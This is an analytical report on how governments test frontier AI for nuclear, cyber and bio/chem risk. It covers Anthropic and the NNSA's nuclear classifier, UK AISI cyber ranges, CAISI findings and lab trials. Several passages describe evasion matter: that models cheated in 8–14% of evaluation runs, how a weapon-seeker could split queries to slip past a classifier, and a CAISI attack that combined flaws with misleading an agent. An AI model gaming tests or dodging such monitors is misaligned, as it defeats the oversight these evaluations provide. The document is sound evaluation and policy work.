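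Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams built the classifier from this list. They and the NNSA tested it on artificial examples. Real conversations would have made the best test, but Anthropic had to protect its users' data and the NNSA had to protect its own secrets. Anthropic took sample prompts from the NNSA, generated hundreds more, ran them all through the classifier and sent the agency the results. NNSA staff checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels of harmful or benign. Anthropic then made corrections, and they repeated the cycle.

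The NNSA's checking was valuable because Anthropic would otherwise have had to check its own answers without knowing the right ones. But the NNSA also supplied the indicators and the sample prompts. If it had overlooked some route to a weapon, the list of indicators would omit it, the test probably would too, and the classifier could still score well.

### What the test can show

Anthropic used more than 300 prompts in this preliminary test, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

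Anthropic's account doesn't give the mix of concerning and harmless prompts, but simple arithmetic recovers it. With no false alarms, every mistake was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. It missed 5.2% of those and got 3.8% of the whole set wrong, so:

share of concerning prompts = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

In a set of 300, that is about 220 concerning prompts and 80 harmless ones.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would still make no mistakes on 80 of them 45% of the time, since 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45. At a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, the chance would be about 5%, so by the usual 95% standard the test shows only that the rate is below about 3.7%. To show that it was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm. The detection rate is better supported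 because the test had more concerning prompts than harmless ones. Its 95% range is about 91% to 97%.

These ranges account only for chance in which prompts were in the test. They apply to real use only if the test prompts resemble what real users write, and Anthropic found that real traffic was "more complex and surprising". Anthropic also doesn't say whether the final figures came from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier. If it reused them, the figures overstate how well the classifier works.

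### Rare events and false alarms

Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce more flags than reviewers can handle, because almost nobody who talks to Claude is designing a nuclear weapon. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is concerning. Then 10 million conversations would include 100 concerning ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag.

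| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are concerning |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370,000 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations, 99% of its flags would be false alarms, and reviewers would have to look through more than 100 to find one conversation that deserved their attention.

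The classifier probably does better in practice than the table suggests. Most people use Claude for things like coding and cooking, which a nuclear classifier has little reason to flag, whereas the harmless test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects and so harder to label. Suppose that only one conversation in 1,000 touches on nuclear subjects, and that the classifier makes mistakes only among those. Even at the pessimistic rate of 3.7%, it would then raise about 370 false alarms in 10 million conversations, and about one flag in five would be correct. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the false-alarm rate it sees in practice.

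During a period of heavy news from the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic caught the mistake with a second step called hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. If a step like this dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept all the real ones, the 10,000 false alarms in the table would fall to 100. So even an imprecise classifier can be useful for choosing which conversations to review, though its flag alone would be a bad reason to close someone's account.

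### The classifier in use

Anthropic deployed the classifier as an experimental addition to its safeguards, on a percentage of Claude's traffic that its account doesn't specify. If Anthropic checked 10% of conversations at random, the classifier would catch fewer than one in ten concerning conversations. But someone designing a weapon would probably need many conversations. If each had the same independent chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one of 20 would be about 86%.

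In Anthropic's main example of success, the classifier identified deliberately concerning prompts that some of the company's red teamers had sent to Claude as part of their routine work. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, because the red teamers did not know that the classifier was running and so had not written the prompts with it in mind. But they still meant the prompts to be concerning, whereas a real weapon-builder who suspected that Anthropic was watching would try to sound like a student.

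The Nth Country physicists' work suggests how he might do it. They used published literature on shock waves, explosives, nuclear physics and reactors, all of which has ordinary uses. He could likewise ask Claude hundreds of questions that are innocent individually and reveal his purpose only in combination. A classifier that judges conversations one at a time may miss this. Reviewing several together could help, but Anthropic describes doing so only for conversations the classifier has already flagged.

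### How much danger was there to remove?

One objection to the project is that the physics of the first bombs dates from the 1940s. If three young physicists could get as far as they did by 1967, it isn't obvious what a chatbot adds.

Wellerstein thinks the hardest part of designing a bomb is being confident that it will work as expected. American and Soviet designers gained that confidence from thousands of test explosions, which they used to calibrate their equations. The NNSA's specialists hold this kind of unpublished knowledge. A model could also provide uplift without revealing any secrets. The Nth Country team consisted of excellent physicists and took three years. If a model allowed average physicists to do the same in six months, many more people could attempt it.

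The Energy Department's reviewers still withhold the list of unclassified works that the physicists consulted and all discussion of those works. The department therefore seems to agree that public information can be dangerous once an expert has selected it.

The objection that states do not need a chatbot is harder to answer. A government that wants a bomb can hire physicists, but it struggles to get plutonium or enriched uranium. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a 1% chance of obtaining the material and a 50% chance of producing a working design. Perfect help with the design would raise its overall chance from 0.5% to 1%, but so would raising its chance of obtaining the material to 2%. Anthropic writes that the indicators concern "nuclear weapons development", which may or may not include making the material, the step where help would matter most.

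Terrorists are a different case because they might steal material instead of making it, and they could do with a much smaller explosion. Wellerstein recalls that the weapons designer Ted Taylor argued in the 1970s that less than a kiloton would be enough for a terrorist who put the bomb in the right place. The Nth Country Experiment provides little evidence about this threat, because the team aimed at a military yield and chose the more difficult design. Selden later said that a terrorist group could certainly develop a nuclear weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources, but such a group would also need a chatbot least. AI help with a design would most benefit people who had obtained the material but had no physicists, and there can't be many of them.

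The classifier probably removes a small risk. It may still be worthwhile, since the harm it guards against would be enormous and a filter on conversations is cheap compared with almost anything else governments do about nuclear weapons. But it took a year of work by NNSA specialists, whose time is scarce, and whether they should have spent that year on Claude depends on what else they would have done.

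### Findings that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude ever gave a worrying answer or whether other weapons experts would have chosen the same indicators. They have to rely on the NNSA and Anthropic, which both gain if the project succeeds. Anthropic presents it as a blueprint for partnerships in other fields.

There is good reason for the secrecy, because a list of the questions that produced dangerous answers would help people who want to do harm. Outsiders would learn little more from a one-line verdict, as the Nth Country Experiment shows. Livermore let its staff say that the design had succeeded but kept nearly everything else secret, and 45 years later Wellerstein could still reasonably wonder whether it would have worked.

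But much of what outsiders lack isn't secret in this sense. Anthropic could publish the number of harmless test prompts, the share of traffic it monitors, the number of flags and the proportion that were justified, without describing any indicators. For the part that must stay secret, the NNSA could ask cleared specialists who had no role in the project to repeat some of the red teaming. Livermore did something similar in 1967, when it had Eby and Germain criticise the physicists' design. Their critique is the main reason to doubt the result, and they could write it because they had access to the classified calculations.

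Any findings from the pilot would also be out of date, because Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are far weaker than the models Anthropic offers in 2026. A reassuring result from 2024 would be little evidence that the newer models are safe. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that it was continuing the evaluations with the NNSA.

### Other companies and the 2026 dispute

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the leading AI companies, and said it was making the resources available to any that wanted them. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. In its announcement, Anthropic did not name any company that had done so, and it is unclear how many have adopted the tool since.

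"Easily" may be an overstatement, because a company would need the indicators, a way to monitor its users' conversations and people to follow up on flagged ones. It would also have to run its own tests, since its users may write differently from Claude's.

It is also unclear whether the collaboration survived Anthropic's dispute with the US government over military uses of its models. In February 2026, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). By then, Claude was available across Livermore, the laboratory that had run the Nth Country Experiment (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology (Exchange Monitor, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence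 Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*). The order and the review may also cover red-teaming, because the NNSA has to run Claude to test it for dangerous knowledge.

Other agencies were working with Anthropic again within months. By June, intelligence agencies had tested its Mythos model with the company, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The government reactivated Anthropic's status as a federal contractor that month, and the Federal Communications Commission restarted a small Claude pilot in July, according to Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*. Relations with the Pentagon stayed bad, and in September the company failed to overturn the Pentagon's decision to label it a risk to military supply chains (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's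 designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). These events don't show what happened to the nuclear work.

In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced that it had set up a cloud environment with Amazon Web Services for information classified as Secret/Restricted Data. The agency could presumably use it to test models from Anthropic or a competitor.

Anthropic can run the existing classifier on Claude's traffic without the agency. But the indicators come from a year of testing older models, and newer ones may be able to help with steps that Claude 3 Sonnet could not. Anthropic would need the NNSA to tell it which new questions to worry about.

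## What have government testers learned about AI and hacking?

The NNSA keeps its findings about Claude secret, but government testers have published many of their results on hacking, including how many attempts the models made and what the attempts cost. UK AISI has tested AI models' hacking abilities since 2023. It started by questioning chatbots, then gave models self-contained puzzles, and now has them attack whole simulated networks.

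### How a test works

The puzzles are capture-the-flag tasks. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system with a weakness, which the model has to find and use to reach the flag. UK AISI grades the tasks by difficulty, up to expert level. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from UK AISI's parent department, DSIT, reported that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

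These scores depend heavily on the set-up. Models don't do the same thing every time, so testers repeat each task, usually five or ten times. They also limit how many tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) the model may read and write. UK AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt at the easier tasks and up to 50 million at the harder ones. A higher limit lets a model try more ideas and recover from more mistakes, so the same model can look much weaker when the limit is low.

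Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it could do for someone who had got around them. The results therefore describe a more dangerous version than the one the public can buy. Scores can also be too high because models cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models did so in 8% to 14% of UK AISI's runs.

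Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to link many steps across many computers. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute first adapted public challenges but found them too simple and unrealistic, with little of the monitoring that real defenders do. It therefore turned to cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone.

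### The 32-step range

UK AISI's best-known range is called The Last Ones. It imitates a company network of about 20 computers, and the attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish the attack.

| Model | Results published | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
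|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | about 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | by August 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The May figures come from UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. An earlier report listed only 2 complete attacks by GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

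Differences of this size mean little with ten attempts. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even the improvement from 3 to 6 could be luck, since two models that each have a true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The average number of steps is more informative because every attempt adds to it, including the failures.

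The number of complete attacks can also rise suddenly when a model becomes only slightly more reliable. If all 32 steps are equally hard, the earlier formula for a chain of steps becomes:

chance of a complete attack = (chance of completing one step)³²

A model that completes each step 90% of the time will finish the whole attack only 3% of the time. At 96.3% per step it will finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4%, 60%. An improvement of two percentage points per step is therefore enough to explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

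An attacker also needs only one success. At a 30% chance per attempt, three independent attempts would give a 66% chance of at least one success. Attempts are cheap. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives UK AISI's costs for a 100-million-token attempt as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. If DeepSeek succeeded only once in 50 attempts, each success would still cost about $60. This assumes that nobody notices the 49 failures, but in a real network, a failed attack may alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

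UK AISI's other range from that period, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure showed almost nothing about whether it could attack a power plant. The newer version, which had the same public name, completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A tester who had seen only the first version would have underestimated the second.

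### How fast the models are improving

UK AISI tracks progress over time by measuring the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of its single tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

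In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The revision makes a large difference:

growth in one year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

If task length doubles every eight months, it grows from 16 minutes to 45 in a year. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows to 94 minutes. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. UK AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

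The estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend heavily on any single model, since leaving one out only moves it between 4.1 and 5.0. It is also close to the 4.2 months that UK AISI derives from METR's separate tests of software engineering. The estimates for the newest models are much less certain. The suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of them, so UK AISI can't tell from these tests whether the models are near their limit or could complete much harder tasks.

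UK AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep its results comparable over the years. It found that without this cap, success rates were too high to calculate a task length.

### What happens when the network has defences?

The Last Ones has no security team and little defensive software, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a route through the network, which a real network may not have. UK AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

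UK AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the American security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has three separate sections, automated protection on its computers and a dedicated machine for administrators. Nobody had planted a route through the network. UK AISI gave the models the goal of taking control of the research section and left them to work out how.

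UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cybersecurity simulation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, UK AISI announced that two had. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, not counting a run that an infrastructure fault cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though UK AISI thought it might succeed with more time or computing power, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

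Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence than 3 in 10. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would have had only a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times. Headlines reported its fastest run, which took five hours and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

UK AISI called these results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. That is reasonable for the models' technical ability, because better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper might have improved their performance. But several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one would be:

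- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems at the start, which UK AISI had not intended. They still had no passwords.
- No security team, human or AI, was watching or responding.
- UK AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked the security updates released since September 2026.

So the success rate of attacks on a real company could be lower than this result. UK AISI plans to fix the error and to test models from both outside and inside the network, which should show how much the head start helped.

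Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

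Haigh's estimate requires knowledge of real networks, which no cyber range can provide. Suppose a model can beat any network that is weaker than Zero Energy and has no security team watching it. To use invented numbers, if 60% of companies have weaker networks and half of those have no security team, 30% of companies are exposed. If only 20% have weaker networks, and half of those have no security team, 10% are exposed. The model's score on the range is the same in both cases, so an AI company needs someone who has seen many real networks to judge how dangerous its model is.

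The result is also relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which includes the ability to carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets". Zero Energy tests something very close to this. The NCSC helped review its defences, which partly settles what "hardened" means, though a sceptic could still object that a network that no one is monitoring isn't hardened.

### What CAISI has published

The US centre, still called CAISI for most of 2026, has said much less about its tests of American models. Its total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 covers every kind of test, including those on biology and chemistry. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that companies often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, that specialists from other agencies may take part, and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. It doesn't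 list the evaluations or their results.

CAISI has published detailed results for Chinese models, which it can obtain without a company's cooperation. In May 2026 it reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model scored 32% on 285 difficult hacking challenges from a teaching platform at Arizona State University, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

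CAISI combined this test with others in software engineering, science, reasoning and mathematics, using a method from exam marking that gives every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score on the same scale. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and each extra 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would complete half the time.

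CAISI concluded from these scores that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the leading American models. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more believable because it committed to its tests in advance and included some that DeepSeek could not have seen. But hacking counted for only a fifth of the overall score, so the eight-month estimate is a poor guide to when open-weight models will match the leading models at hacking.

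CAISI (2026) and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed 17 steps of The Last Ones on average, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then roughly five months old. In a Carnegie Mellon University test with 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so on about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

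The NCSC assumes, based on UK AISI's reporting, that open-weight models trail frontier models by four to six months, and it expects them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. If so, OpenAI's safeguards on Astra will delay the danger by a few months, since people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. UK AISI has warned, though, that past lags don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

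CAISI's most concrete published finding about an American product came from a July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the CAISI team found two new security flaws but at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. The team then combined the flaws with a way of misleading the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on websites. A specialist in only conventional security or only AI might have missed it.

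### The cryptography statement

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the three US bodies confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. They assessed the discoveries with the companies and judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The three bodies did not name the affected systems.

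On the same day, the NSA told the agencies that run national-security systems to upgrade their encryption and to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix at once. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA as calling the discoveries, alongside advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". Quantum computers are still under development, but they could break some of today's encryption far faster than ordinary machines.

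The two statements are compatible, because the agencies ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. An immediate threat might affect only a few systems. A threat can also be significant before it is immediate, because adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Suppose a department finishes replacing its encryption at the start of 2031, the date that American and British officials are aiming for, and its files must stay secret for ten years. An attack that first becomes practical in 2039 would still expose files it sent in 2029 and 2030.

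They haven't published their reasoning, but such a judgement requires checking the mathematics, which the companies and academic cryptographers could do. It also depends on where the weakened methods are in use, including in military and intelligence systems that outsiders can't inspect, and on whether a hostile state has found the same weakness and how much encrypted material it has already collected. The NSA protects the government's most sensitive systems and spies on foreign ones, so it is better placed to answer these questions than any AI company.

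The public can't check the answer because it doesn't know which methods are affected, how much computing power an attack would take, or what the agencies would have counted as widespread. Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data* quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed: "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet." Cloudflare, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others publicly supported the government's advice to upgrade. Their support shows that people who know more than the public take the problem seriously, but it isn't an independent check, because some of these companies made the discoveries or helped assess them. The NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it may have its own reasons to stay quiet about a weakness.

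The secrecy is easier to defend here than for the nuclear classifier, because naming the weak method would show attackers where to look before anyone had time to replace it. But that reason no longer applies once the upgrade is complete, and the agencies could then publish the discoveries and their original assessment. Two days before the statement, Anthropic had announced a theoretical method that quantum computers might use even against newer encryption. CBS News reported that a group that reviews cryptographic research had publicly described such threats as largely hypothetical. People who weren't briefed on the undisclosed discoveries can't assess them in the same way.

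### Could a private evaluator have done this?

Much of the testing didn't need a government. Running a model ten times, counting tokens and calculating a doubling time are ordinary research methods. CAISI took hacking tasks from two universities. SpecterOps designed and built the ranges behind UK AISI's research on multi-step attacks, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers dozens of ready-made scenarios to other customers. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, provides ranges that anyone can use to test models, including on how well they get past the defences of individual computers.

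Outsiders can also assess the published evidence. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* compiled everything public about Mythos Preview, including the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 had matched it on a range of tests without causing the same alarm.

Private testers don't always reach the same conclusion as UK AISI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports perfect average scores on two groups of single tasks but no successful attack on "fully hardened targets". The version of the model that UK AISI tested beat a hardened network in every completed run. Both results may be right, because the testers used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. On Irregular's evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If those tasks resemble avoiding a real security team, the new model had improved least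 at the skill that Zero Energy didn't test.

The government mostly added judgement about the world outside the test. The NCSC could say how Zero Energy compares with the networks it sees, and the NSA could help decide whether a mathematical discovery put real systems in danger. A private firm with many clients knows some of this, but it sees only its clients' networks, and those clients probably take security more seriously than most organisations.

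UK AISI said in April that it would add active monitoring and real-time response to its ranges. To make these realistic, it needs to know how quickly security teams notice an intruder, which alarms they ignore and how long they take to shut an attack down. The NCSC helps organisations deal with serious attacks and should have good evidence on all of this. UK AISI would probably learn more from a range built on that evidence than from another undefended network that takes more steps to attack.

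## What can biological and chemical defence experts add?

UK AISI can run a model against a simulated network and count how many steps it completes. Nobody can run an equivalent test for a biological weapon, because a full rehearsal would be dangerous and would probably break international law. Evaluators therefore test parts of the work, or harmless imitations of it, and someone has to judge how far the results apply to a real weapon. Biological and chemical defence experts can help make that judgement because they know where real weapons programmes stalled.

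### Why instructions are not enough

Many of those programmes got stuck because they lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. An experienced baker can feel when dough is ready, but a recipe that says "knead until ready" does little to help someone who can't. In a laboratory, tacit knowledge includes keeping a culture free of contamination and seeing at a glance that cells are unhealthy. Teams have it too, since people who have worked together for years know whom to ask when a batch fails.

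The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make both biological and chemical weapons, with the same leaders and money. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed both efforts in *Aum Shinrikyo*. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, they relied on extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row.

The sect's biological programme failed: from 1990 it tried to make and spread botulinum toxin, and later anthrax, but its attacks are not known to have killed anyone. The anthrax it sprayed from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 was a vaccine strain, harmless to people. Seiichi Endo, who led the work, had studied viruses as a graduate student, but these weapons required growing bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig said in remarks reproduced in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*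 (2011).

The sect did better with chemistry. It killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. Its attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed 13 and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Danzig attributes this to the fact that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. But the sect's large chemical plant never worked as planned, and members hurriedly made a small, impure batch of sarin for the Tokyo attack. If Danzig is right, an AI model that gives equally good written help in biology and chemistry is more dangerous in chemistry.

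A single sect is weak evidence for a general rule. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that several senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years of the Tokyo attack. The predicted attack had not happened 25 years later. Danzig and his co-authors still warn against taking comfort from Aum's failures, comparing such groups to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty.

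The Soviet Union had far better scientists than Aum and still struggled. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The American programme had about 4,000 by the end of the Second World War, according to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She reports that when Moscow moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the staff needed several years to make the process work, even with detailed written procedures from military sites and help from those sites' specialists. She also blames secrecy, which kept scientists in different units from comparing notes.

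The Soviet case may overstate the difficulty for terrorists. The Soviet military wanted a weapon it could make by the tonne, store and put on missiles, while a terrorist group could manage with much less. But the case shows that even people with full instructions and years of training may need someone beside them who has done the work before.

### Project Bacchus

In the late 1990s, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction, built a germ-production plant in the Nevada desert from equipment on open sale, for about $1.6 million. Project Bacchus, as it was called, tested whether a terrorist group or small state could build such a plant and what signs might give it away.

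The plant never made a dangerous germ. Its two production runs, in 1999 and 2000, made biopesticides, according to reporting by Judith Miller that emptywheel's *Project BACUS Facility at Dugway Has Both Fermentation and Weaponization Capabilities* (2011) discusses. A report card from the WMD Terrorism Research Center, which cited Miller's book *Germs* as its source, nevertheless called the project the first hard evidence that non-state groups could produce sophisticated biological weapons. That claim goes too far, because the project's builders had the support of a defence agency. The project did show that the need for money and equipment would not stop such a group, but Aum had both and its biological programme still failed.

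When the press revealed the project in September 2001, officials denied that it had broken the treaty, but Infection Control Today's *US Government Admits Defensive Germ Research* said the work "does push the treaty". The treaty's first article, quoted in *Biological Weapons Convention*, bars states from making or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, so a plant can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. An early British proposal would also have banned research aimed at producing weapons, but American and Soviet diplomats left research out of the text.

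A second secret project, in which the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, was harder to defend because the treaty's ban on devices for delivering germs in war has no exception for protective work. Critics of both projects objected that the United States would have been deeply suspicious of another country that did the same things in secret. A government that asked an AI model to design a new pathogen, to learn whether the model could, would invite the same suspicion.

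### A laboratory trial with novices

Bacchus tested equipment with skilled people, whereas Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave novices a fully equipped laboratory to see whether AI could make up for their lack of skill. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence.

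The participants received safety training and a set of goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One could search the web, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The staff who marked the results didn't know which group had produced them.

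| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| What the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. With only nine successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, an 80% chance would have required about 310 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

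After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.3 times, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Even at the top of that range, AI would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to only about 16%.

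The AI users got further before failing. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. But the people who used AI most did no better at that task than those who used it least. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

The trial also left out some of the steps at which real programmes failed. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, join the tasks into one continuous process or spread anything. National-security experts sat on the trial's advisory board with virologists and biosecurity specialists. The board advised on the design, assessed the risk of publishing and authorised publication.

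### A test made of questions

DualChem is a much cheaper kind of test. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, developed it with CAISSI under a research agreement from February 2025 and released it in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts selected its 600 chemistry questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic, and their answers could be used for good or harm, whereas earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests.

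Scale tested about 30 models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best managed about 67%. Their ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and they usually answered even questions they had identified as dual-use. Answering isn't always a mistake, because chemists ask such questions every day. More worryingly, the models were no more likely to refuse questions they rated high-risk and low-benefit than ones they rated low-risk and high-benefit.

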